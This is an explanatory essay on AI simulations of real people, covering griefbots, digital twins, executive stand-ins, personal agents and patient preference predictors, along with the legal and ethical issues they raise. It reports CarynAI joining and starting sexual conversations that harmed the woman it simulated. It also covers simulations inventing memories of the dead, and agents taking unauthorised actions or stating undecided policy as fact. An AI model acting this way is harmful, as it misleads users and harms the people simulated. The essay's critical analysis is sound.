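Caryn Marjorie, a social media influencer, chose to have a simulation made of herself. According to The Conversation, a company called Forever Voices released it in 2023 as CarynAI, and fans could talk to it for a dollar a minute. They spent $70,000 in the first week.

Marjorie's posts showed everyday moments, travel and selfies, and she expected CarynAI to treat fans much as she would. Many users became sexually aggressive, and the clone's replies complied. It also started sexual conversations. When the record doesn't cover a subject, the user's messages can steer the model's reply. Charging by the minute also gave the operator little reason to end a conversation.

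After the head of Forever Voices was arrested for attempted arson, Marjorie sold the rights to use her digital version to another company, BanterAI, which wanted its version to be friendly instead of romantic. Users still made sexual advances, and Marjorie said CarynAI's replies disturbed her most. She ended this version in early 2024, but Forever Voices kept its own version running without her.

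Fans knew they were talking to an AI, and few can have believed Marjorie had written the replies. A notice saying "This is an AI" would not have helped her, because she was harmed by the simulation using her name and voice to take part in fantasies she found frightening.

### Simulated relatives

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had spent at least a month talking to a simulation of someone who had died. Half had recreated a grandparent. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, sometimes along with other software.

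The users chose what to tell the software, so the record was largely a survivor's account of the dead person. One woman left out anything about her grandmother that she considered a private family matter. Another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. An answer that fully matches such a record can still misrepresent the person.

The woman who had left out the family matters once showed her simulated grandmother an old photo. The simulation replied that the day had been very windy, and that when it told her to wear her scarf, she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this and wondered whether she had forgotten a real event, "or did the agent invent it?"

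Even if the photo showed a scarf, it could not show what anyone had said. The journalist knew that his twin's party story was false, but this woman could not check the reply against her own memory, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

Another participant felt guilty for having thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She talked to the simulation and felt as though her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real", she told the researchers, but it made her feel better. The software told her something her grandmother may never have said, but she was not deceived about its source.

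When a simulated uncle forgot things, his nephew put it down to old age, which made the simulation more believable. Replies that contradicted what other users remembered reminded them that they were talking to software.

Li and Lan recruited people from online communities that discuss digital mourning, and they acknowledge that this may explain why most participants liked the simulations. They relied on users' own descriptions and did not test anyone's memory. The scarf story shows that a simulation can make someone unsure about the past, but it doesn't show that the woman came to remember the event.

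### When an invention becomes a memory

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward calls this danger mnemonic distortion. Her paper *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion* (Philosophy & Technology, 3 November 2026) defines it as a harm in which generated misrepresentations "become incorporated into our memory of the deceased", so that some of what a survivor believes about the dead person comes from the software. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes the paper at length.

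Ward's explanation begins with the fact that true and invented replies look the same, because they appear on the same screen, in the same style, and apparently from the same speaker. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because the familiar parts are correct, you also accept the parts that are new to you, and nothing on the page shows which of those, if any, the biographer made up.

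Ward argues that people also tend to overestimate how accurate language models are and to trust a source more when it responds to them, and grief can make it harder to think critically.

One objection is that memory is never a faithful record. People imagine what a dead parent would have said, and hearing a sibling's version of a childhood event can change their own. Ward accepts this but argues that simulations carry a particular risk because the user did not create the distortion and cannot easily check it. A sibling can be questioned and may admit to having been too young to remember, while the simulation gives its version in the voice of the person who would have known.

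Ward argues that the software produces new claims even for users who say they want only to feel close to the dead person, not to get information. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news comes away with an idea of what he would have thought.

Ward says the risk of this harm depends on the simulation's design, and does not think the harm is inevitable. For example, when a user shares a photo, the simulation could ask what they remember about that day instead of inventing an event, though the user's answer could still be wrong.

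Experiments on other topics show that AI can distort memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people in four groups watched a video of a crime. One group then answered questions from a chatbot that wrote its own replies, and five of the questions were misleading. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the group that answered a survey. A week later, they still had about as many false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs.

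SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a related study by Sim, Eiger and Kohno. People watched a short animated clip and then read an AI summary that got a detail wrong, and their memories shifted to match the summary.

In both studies, people had just seen a brief video of strangers. Years spent with the person might make a mourner's memories harder to change. But the events may be decades old, with no recording to check, and the mourner may want the new story to be true. The size of the effect on mourners is unknown.

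Many mourners may not care much about errors. Hulick (2026), in *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners*, reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than perfect accuracy in making a simulated relative feel real. The nephew who excused his uncle's lapses is an example.

This finding is a good reason not to judge these simulations by survey accuracy alone. Someone who takes comfort in the forgiveness while knowing it is unreal has perhaps got what they wanted. But Ward's argument suggests that feeling real makes a simulation more likely to distort memory, because a familiar manner makes invented details easier to accept. Comforting one mourner can also cause trouble for another. A son who tells his sister "Mum says she never minded about the house" is passing on a machine's claim to someone who did not choose to consult it.

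### Harms that remain when the guess is right

Better predictions would prevent some of these harms but not all of them.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Would a correct guess prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to reputation | The source person | Mostly, though a true view can also embarrass someone |
| Loss of control over one's own positions | The source person | No |
| Reliance on a bad answer | The listener | Yes |
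| Distorted memories | Survivors | In part: they have the right idea of the person but may remember a statement nobody made |
| Stereotyping | People who resemble the source person | No |

Suppose Ana opposes driverless buses but keeps quiet about it because her daughter works for the transport agency. If a model simulating her correctly guesses her view and tells a neighbour, it reveals something she had decided not to say. A wrong guess would harm her differently, by attributing to her a view she doesn't hold. In both cases, she loses the choice of whether to speak and to whom.

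A model stereotypes a person when it fills a gap in their record with the typical view of people like them. If a reader consults ten simulated bus drivers and all ten give that view, the views of the real drivers who disagree are left out. Each reply seems plausible by itself, and most may be right, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain.

### Claims based on the use of a name

In the United States, the right of publicity, which is mostly state law, gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. Angwin's complaint is based on this right and on a claim that Superhuman unjustly enriched itself. New York requires a business to get a living person's written consent before using their name "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade". Under California's common law, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity to its own advantage, without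 consent, and that this caused injury.

Neither rule requires the invented words to be wrong. Even if Angwin had agreed with every comment, she could still object to the company selling them under her name. Schneider (2026) warns in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that this risk extends to every business that uses AI in its marketing, customer service or operations.

Courts have let similar claims against AI companies go ahead. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* explains that in 2023 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim by Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, against the maker of a face-swapping app. California allows a defence for products that significantly transform a person's identity into something new. A digital twin company might try this defence, but it would be awkward to argue after advertising how closely the twin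 resembles the person.

In July 2025 a New York federal judge allowed two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, to pursue publicity and contract claims against Lovo, a company that sold copies of their voices. The judge dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) notes that copyright protects the original recordings but not the abstract qualities of a voice. Copyright is also unlikely to help Ana, because a new sentence about driverless buses copies nothing she said.

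False endorsement is a claim under federal trademark law that applies when people are likely to think, wrongly, that someone sponsors or approves of a product. An invented opinion can qualify if it reads as approval of something for sale, but a view on the death penalty normally would not. The dismissal of the actors' trademark claims against Lovo may not help a company that uses a person's real name, because Lovo sold its voices under the made-up names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

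### Defamation and other claims about false statements

Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A claim about what someone believes is a statement of fact, so "Ana opposes driverless buses" is false if she supports them. Damage is harder to show, because few people would think less of her for either view.

In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the US Supreme Court recognised that a made-up quotation can harm someone by attributing an untrue factual claim to them, or by making them look bad for having said it. A model simulating Ana harms her in the first way if it says "I used to skip the brake checks", and in the second if it invents a racist remark.

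The Court also noted that readers might not take a quotation as the speaker's actual words if the author makes clear that it is a reconstruction. Labels can therefore affect liability. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. It did so partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have treated the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. The journalist had also checked the claim and never published it. A company that prints a twin's reply without a warning would have a weaker defence.

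Many US states also recognise a claim called false light, which covers false portrayals that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if they don't damage the subject's reputation. It can cover invented opinions, but only when they reach a wide audience. New York, where Angwin lives, does not recognise it.

English law prohibits falsely naming someone as the author of a work. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark used this rule against the Evening Standard, which had printed parodies of his diaries. The newspaper named the real writer, but the judge found that the format still misled a substantial number of readers. A simulation's one-line answer may be too short to count as a "work".

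### Data-protection rules on accuracy

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people can ask them to correct errors. Personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person, so a stored guess about Ana's views probably counts. Unlike defamation law, these rules apply even if the guess does not damage her reputation. A guess about her politics also needs a stronger legal basis, because the law gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions.

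Whether a record of a guess is inaccurate may depend on how it describes the guess. If Ana supports driverless buses, the entry "Ana opposes driverless buses" is wrong, but "The model predicted that Ana would oppose driverless buses, with a probability of 67%" is still a true account of what the model did. Britain's data regulator takes a similar approach to opinions, which are not inaccurate just because the person disagrees, as long as the record makes clear that they are opinions. But courts might be less willing to accept this distinction if the organisation treats the prediction as a fact about Ana.

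The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so it would rarely apply to a user who builds a simulation for private use. The company that provides the software still has duties, though. Countries can also make exemptions for journalism.

### Laws on digital replicas

Most laws on digital replicas deal with copies of a person's voice or appearance. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for example, added a person's voice to the state's protections against unauthorised use. A text-only twin can invent opinions without copying either. Expert Review used names and written comments, so a law limited to voices and faces would not have stopped it.

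The proposed federal NO FAKES Act has the same gap. The Authors Guild supports the bill but has urged Congress to add protection against the unauthorised use of authors' names. The bill was still a proposal in March 2026, when the Guild commented on Angwin's suit.

The table applies these claims to three statements that Ana's twin might invent while she is alive. The ratings are rough judgements because laws differ by state and country.

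| Claim | Advertisement: "Ana backs driverless buses" | Newsletter: "Ana opposes driverless buses" | Newsletter: "Ana admits she skipped brake checks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Strong, even if she does back them | Weak, since news reporting is usually exempt | Weak, since news reporting is usually exempt |
| False endorsement | Possible if customers would recognise her | Weak | Weak |
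| Defamation | Weak | Weak | Strong if false |
| Data accuracy (EU) | Possible | Possible, unless a journalism exemption applies | Possible, unless a journalism exemption applies |
| Replica laws | Only if it copies her voice or appearance | None | None |

The second statement is a typical wrong guess about a private person, and Ana has little protection against it outside data-protection law. People who merely resemble her have even less, because a member of a large group generally cannot sue for defamation over a claim about the whole group.

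Most of these claims also disappear or weaken after death. In the United States and Britain, nobody can defame the dead, and the GDPR leaves any protection of their data to individual countries. California protects names and likenesses for 70 years after death, but only if they had commercial value, which might help Carl Sagan's heirs but not most families. England's rule on false authorship lasts 20 years after death. None of these laws deals with a survivor's altered memory, and the woman with the scarf story had set up the simulation herself.

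### What consent covers

Consent to be simulated does not cover every use. Lehrman and Sage agreed to make recordings, but Loeb & Loeb report that Lovo's employees told the two actors the recordings were only for internal and academic research. The company then sold the cloned voices for podcasts and advertisements. The court's decision to let the contract claim proceed shows that a company cannot count on permission for one purpose to cover another, though it does not mean the actors have won.

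Unforeseen subjects are more difficult, because the purpose may be the same one the person agreed to. Marjorie had agreed to let fans chat with a version of her, and the sexual conversations were still chats with fans. Whether her permission covered them would depend on the contract. A broad licence to generate "conversations" might protect the operator from a publicity claim even when the person being simulated finds the replies appalling.

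Some laws require more precise terms. When consent is the legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR, it must be specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Since 2025, California has refused to enforce certain contracts for digital replicas of performers unless the contract describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms or a lawyer or union represented the performer. This law also applies only to voice and likeness.

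Granting even a very broad licence does not mean endorsing each answer. Ana can let a company run a twin that discusses any subject without accepting its replies as her own views. After she dies, her heirs cannot confirm what she would have thought about a new kind of bus, even if they can license her name.

A contract can settle much of this in advance. Ana could allow questions about buses and money, exclude politics and sex, and require the twin to decline any subject the contract does not mention. She could also insist on access to the chat logs and a deadline by which every company holding a copy must delete it if she withdraws. Marjorie was able to end the version BanterAI ran, but she needed the same power over the copy Forever Voices had kept.

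## Answers that bind someone: personal agents and patients who cannot be asked

A twin needs more than permission to simulate Ana before it can make promises or decisions for her. But some people give a simulation that power, and illness can leave a person unable to decide anything. In these cases, a wrong guess by the twin can commit Ana to selling her car or influence whether a hospital keeps her alive.

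### Asking an executive's stand-in about an undecided policy

Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, first used an AI agent to help him write drafts. According to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), he gave it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He liked the results enough to let Circle's more than 1,000 employees try out ideas on it before bringing them to him. He could correct a draft before sending it, but he can hardly check every reply to an employee in advance.

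Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) warns that such doubles can make things up. This does little harm if the employee is only rehearsing and will soon hear from the real executive, but more if the employee takes the reply as final.

Suppose a company has a similar agent, and an employee asks it whether staff can still work remotely next year. The chief executive has not decided, but she once praised remote work in an interview, so the agent replies, "Yes, we're keeping it." The employee then signs a lease in another city.

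Ana probably had a view on the death penalty before anyone asked her twin about it, but a company policy doesn't exist until someone with authority adopts it, so the agent had no policy to report yet. If the chief executive herself had said "we're keeping it", that could have settled the matter. The same words from the agent would be misleading, even if she later decided the same way, because they suggest that someone has already made the decision.

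The employee has good reasons to rely on the reply. The company provided the agent and encouraged staff to use it. The agent's record includes internal messages the employee can't see, so a confident "yes" could reflect a decision the company hasn't announced.

A safer reply would be: "I found no policy for next year. The chief executive spoke in favour of remote work in a 2024 interview, but only the personnel office can confirm what will happen." The builder could require this kind of answer for any question about pay, jobs or working conditions unless the agent can cite a current policy.

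Stand-ins that only give advice carry less risk. The Star reports that a chatbot version of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has about 100 conversations a day, and few users will think its business tips commit him to anything. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, hoped his double would answer questions from prospective customers, but the idea didn't catch on. A wrong answer from that double could lead a customer to buy a product that doesn't do what they need.

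A stand-in can also remain in use after the person it simulates has lost the authority to decide. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes the start-up Sensay's plan to make AI versions of departing employees so that companies can keep consulting them. An AI version of a former manager might explain why the manager chose a supplier, but the manager no longer has the authority to choose the next one.

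### When an agent's statement is binding

In common-law countries, an agent can bind the person they act for (the principal) if the principal has allowed them to act (actual authority) or has led other people to believe so (apparent authority). If Ana tells a buyer that her nephew is handling the sale of her car, she may have to honour the price he agrees, even if she had privately told him to ask for more.

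American legal doctrine generally treats software as its user's tool rather than as a legal agent, but the user can still be responsible for what it does. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for someone who never reviewed its actions. If Ana lets a personal agent sell her car by e-mail and it accepts $500 too little, the buyer can probably hold her to the deal unless the price was an obvious mistake.

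A company can also be liable for a false statement that isn't part of a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger damages for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known which part of the website to trust.

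The employee with the new lease would have a harder case, because the company had no policy for the agent to misstate. The employee would probably have to show that the reply was a promise. American courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. "Yes, we're keeping it" sounds much more like a promise than "she would probably keep it", so wording an inference in the third person can reduce legal risk as well as confusion.

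### Act, report or ask first

A personal agent that doesn't know its user's preference can act on its best guess, act and report what it did, or ask first. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how hard a mistake would be to correct, and how much trouble asking would cause.

Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy a train ticket to her daughter's town but doesn't say when she wants to leave. From her past trips, the agent estimates an 80% chance that she wants the morning train. Answering a question takes $3 worth of Ana's time and attention, and reading a report takes $1 worth. If she learns of a mistake right away, exchanging a flexible ticket costs $5 and replacing a fixed one costs $60. If she finds out only on the day of travel, a mistake with either ticket costs $60.

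| What the agent does | Expected cost, flexible ticket | Expected cost, fixed ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the morning ticket and says nothing | $12 (0.2 × 60) | $12 (0.2 × 60) |
| Buys it and reports | $2 (1 + 0.2 × 5) | $13 (1 + 0.2 × 60) |
| Asks first | $3 | $3 |

Reporting works well for the flexible ticket because Ana can still fix a mistake for a $5 exchange fee. With the fixed ticket, she would only learn sooner that she had lost the money. For the flexible ticket, asking costs $2 more than reporting, so the agent should ask only if it is less than 60% sure, when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the $5 fee is more than $2. For the fixed ticket, the cheapest alternative to asking is to buy and say nothing. The agent should then ask whenever it is less than 95% sure, because the chance of a mistake multiplied by the $60 loss is more than the $3 cost of a question.

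Waiting for an answer can also cost money. If there is a 20% chance that the fare will rise by $50 before Ana replies, the expected cost of asking goes from $3 to $13, which is more than the $12 cost of buying the fixed ticket and saying nothing. The agent would then do better to buy a flexible ticket and tell Ana, if that ticket costs less than $10 more than the fixed one.

An agent can also look for the answer before interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents and can't answer all of their questions at once. Once an agent has finished the work it can do without the missing information, the best policy decides whether to search again or ask by comparing the number of failed searches with two thresholds. When the agent has more work that doesn't depend on the answer, it may do better to ask sooner, because it can keep working while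 it waits. It can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's mistakes can last beyond the conversation, and that one unchecked assumption can shape every step after it. If planning a trip requires five independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59% (0.9⁵). One question about the whole plan may then be better than five guesses or five interruptions.

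A personal agent can commit someone to a public position as well as spend their money. Suppose a neighbour e-mails Ana a petition against driverless buses. Her agent may correctly estimate a 67% chance that she would sign, but if it signs and she disagrees, removing her name won't make people forget that they saw it. The agent should ask her first, because the petition can usually wait until she replies.

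### Whether current agents ask

*iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven leading agents 130 smartphone tasks with missing details. The agents could infer some preferences from the user's past activity but had to ask about others. They struggled most to recognise which information they could get only by asking. Encouraging them to ask produced more questions, including unnecessary ones.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models did not reliably distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle what to do from cases where they don't. The paper warns that an agent may therefore take an action the user never authorised and present it as the user's preference. This is the same mistake as printing Ana's predicted opinion as her own, but acting on the prediction has further consequences.

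People don't fully agree on when an agent should ask, either. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged 156 proposed actions, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently, and chose whether the agent should act, ask for approval, request missing information or refuse. The majority favoured acting in 69 cases and asking for approval in 71. The students' agreement was 0.543 on whether the agent should simply act and 0.437 on which of the four responses it should give, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One general rule can't settle this disagreement, so it makes sense to let each user set limits on spending, recipients and subjects.

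Asking also works poorly when the user doesn't have a preference yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping agents with simulated customers, including some who formed their preferences during the conversation. All the models recommended products well when given the customer's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when they had to learn those preferences through conversation. Access to the customer's past ratings helped little, while full catalogue descriptions of the products mentioned in the conversation helped considerably more.

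Real users sometimes discover what to specify by watching an agent get it wrong. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants said they often left out details, such as a toothpaste brand, until they saw the agent choose against their preference. An agent that asks Ana what she prefers in a train trip may get a vague answer. If it shows her two actual trains before paying, she can react to them before a mistake costs her money.

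Preferences can also change during a task. *AcCoRD* (2026) introduced a test for this because earlier tests involving a user assumed fixed preferences. An agent that asked Ana about trains on Monday may need to ask again on Friday if her daughter has changed the date of the visit.

### The order of decisions for patients

Suppose Ana has a severe stroke and can no longer communicate. Doctors need to know whether to keep her on a ventilator, a machine that breathes for her, and the decision can't wait for certainty about what she would have wanted.

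Under the American Medical Association's ethics guidance, doctors should identify a surrogate to decide for a patient who cannot. The surrogate is the person the patient appointed or, if they appointed no one, usually a relative or someone else close to them. Decisions should follow any preferences in the patient's medical record or advance directive, a document stating their wishes in case they lose the ability to decide.

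If these don't settle the question, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have chosen, based on the patient's views about life, illness and medical treatment. This is called substituted judgment. When the patient's preferences and values are unknown and can't reasonably be inferred, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests, considering likely suffering, benefit and quality of life. If there is no surrogate, or a disagreement can't be resolved, doctors should consult an ethics committee or a similar body.

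This order roughly matches the stated, implied and absent labels. But when the record contains nothing useful, a survey twin can leave the answer blank, while doctors must still choose a treatment. They can decide in Ana's best interests without claiming that she would have made the same choice.

The order varies between countries. In England and Wales, unless the patient has made a valid advance refusal of the treatment, decisions are based on the patient's best interests from the start. The person deciding must still consider the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, as far as they can reasonably find them out.

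### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler describe their 2006 review of 16 studies that asked patients whether they would want certain treatments in hypothetical situations, then asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors did worse than the surrogates.

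Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could test the rule, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Both scores are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

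The errors may occur partly because people assume their partners think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life choices for themselves and predict their partner's. They expected their partners to choose much as they would themselves.

Discussing a patient's wishes in advance may also make relatives more confident without making them more accurate. In the research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew*, the only apparent effect of earlier discussions was that surrogates were less likely to say they didn't know their partner's preference. A daughter's certainty about Ana's wishes is therefore weak evidence unless she can say what Ana told her and when.

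Statistical models can predict a patient's wishes about as well as relatives can. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, one used information likely to be in medical records, and one added personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with up to 70.6% accuracy. The study tested only this decision, so it doesn't show how well the models would predict a choice about a ventilator.

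Language models have reached similar accuracy on other treatment choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of choices in one experiment, after seeing some of each person's earlier choices. In another, accuracy was 53% after five sample questions and 64% after ten, and improved little after that. The model did better when the treatments differed more noticeably. A short set of medical choices might therefore help Ana's predictor more than years of unrelated e-mail, though a person has to make those choices before falling ill.

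### A predictor built from one patient's record

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people with characteristics similar to the patient's want. Critics objected that relying on group statistics doesn't respect the patient's own values, even when the prediction is right.

To answer this, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would fine-tune a language model on material such as a patient's e-mails, interviews and health records. In a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype.

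Earp and colleagues also misread evidence from another field. They cite the interview twins of Park and colleagues and say that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The twins matched only about 69% of answers, close to the 68% for surrogates. These two figures are not directly comparable, because many survey questions had more than two options and the survey did not test treatment choices.

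Marchegiani (2026) raises a more basic objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's record contains relevant statements, doctors and relatives should read those statements, with their dates and context, instead of a model's version of them. If it contains none, the model can only guess from what similar people tend to want. Written in the patient's voice, that guess could read "Please keep me alive, I'm scared of dying", which would distress relatives and look like evidence of what the patient wanted.

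Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would quote a patient's statements for and against a treatment, with links to their sources. Suppose a patient spent years defending her church's opposition to ending life support, but recently told a friend she had doubts. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the more frequent view, while the search tool could show both. The tool could also reveal doubts she had hidden from her family, so Marchegiani suggests someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

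This is a strong argument against fine-tuning a model and hiding its evidence, but a search tool has to make inferences too. In Marchegiani's example, it lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence that the patient may want treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not. Neither mentions life support. To count either as evidence for or against treatment, the tool needs a premise about religious people or organ donors, much as a model does when it predicts from a profile.

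Many weak clues together may also support a useful estimate when no single statement settles the question. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could give reasons that people can check, such as an old e-mail in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain state. A tool could combine the two approaches by showing the original passages first, then an estimate marked as an inference. Relatives should still judge the e-mail itself rather than the model's account of it.

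### Accuracy, autonomy and fairness

Some critics think even a correct prediction would fail to respect a patient's autonomy. Marco Annoni argues that respecting autonomy means following a choice the person made, and that a preference inferred from old messages is not a choice. Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates already have to infer what patients would want, usually with little certainty, and that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would give them more evidence. This reply justifies consulting a predictor, but it doesn't give the output the authority of an advance directive.

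There is also disagreement about what a predictor should predict. Suppose a patient would refuse an injected drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. A perfect simulation of their behaviour would refuse it too. Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should instead recommend the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. This may be better for the patient, but it makes the system harder to test, because researchers can't simply compare its answer with the patient's.

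Predictions are hard to check once a patient has lost capacity, and patients who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are close to losing capacity. The same tests should include relatives' predictions and simple population rules, since a personalised model that can't beat them adds cost and privacy risks for little benefit.

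Families might find it hard to disagree with a number from a machine. Earp and colleagues respond that using a P4 should normally be optional and that people should remain responsible for the decision. They add that disagreeing with the prediction could lead relatives to notice that they are following their own wishes instead of the patient's. The disagreement could also put more pressure on someone already grieving, and only tests with real families can show which effect is more common.

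A predictor may also serve some patients worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. A model could mistake the lack of such an order for a wish to be treated.

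The best time to use a predictor may be while the patient can still check its answers. Critics of the P4 would prefer to spend the money on advance directives, but Earp and colleagues point out that decades of effort to get people to write them have had limited success. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest a use that could satisfy both sides, in which the model drafts a directive for the person to correct and approve while still well. If Ana did this, her directive would record her own preference about ventilators, and no one would have to rely on the model's guess.

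### Why declining is not neutral

If Ana's digital twin gives no answer to a survey question, the researcher has a blank cell, but her treatment will continue or stop even if a predictor produces no estimate of whether she would want the ventilator. Her daughter may decide based on what the daughter herself would want, or the hospital may continue treatment by default.

Suppose a well-tested predictor gives a 65% chance that Ana would refuse further ventilation. If this estimate is withheld and treatment continues, Ana gets the option she is less likely to want. Even so, doctors shouldn't necessarily stop treatment, because they can stop ventilation later but can't reverse death.

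If the family considers wrongly stopping treatment three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the expected harm is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for stopping and 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for continuing. They should continue for now, perhaps for a fixed period, and look for more evidence. If they find a letter that raises the chance of refusal from 65% to 85%, the expected harm becomes 0.45 for stopping and 0.85 for continuing, so they should stop. The factor of three is also a judgement about Ana's values. Someone who fears being kept alive by machines more than dying would choose a much lower number.

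When a decision can't be avoided, the people making it may be owed the model's estimate, as long as tests on similar decisions show that it adds to what they already know. The estimate should come with a clear account of its basis: "We found no statement by Ana about ventilators. Based on her other records and the choices of similar people, we estimate a 65% chance that she would refuse one. In tests, estimates like this were right about two times in three." A guess from an untested digital twin doesn't meet this condition and could distract the family from better evidence.

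The case for giving an estimate is strongest when nobody can ask the person and waiting would itself decide the matter. By contrast, the company can tell the employee asking about remote work that it has not decided, and the employee can wait before signing a lease. A personal agent can usually wait for Ana's answer too.
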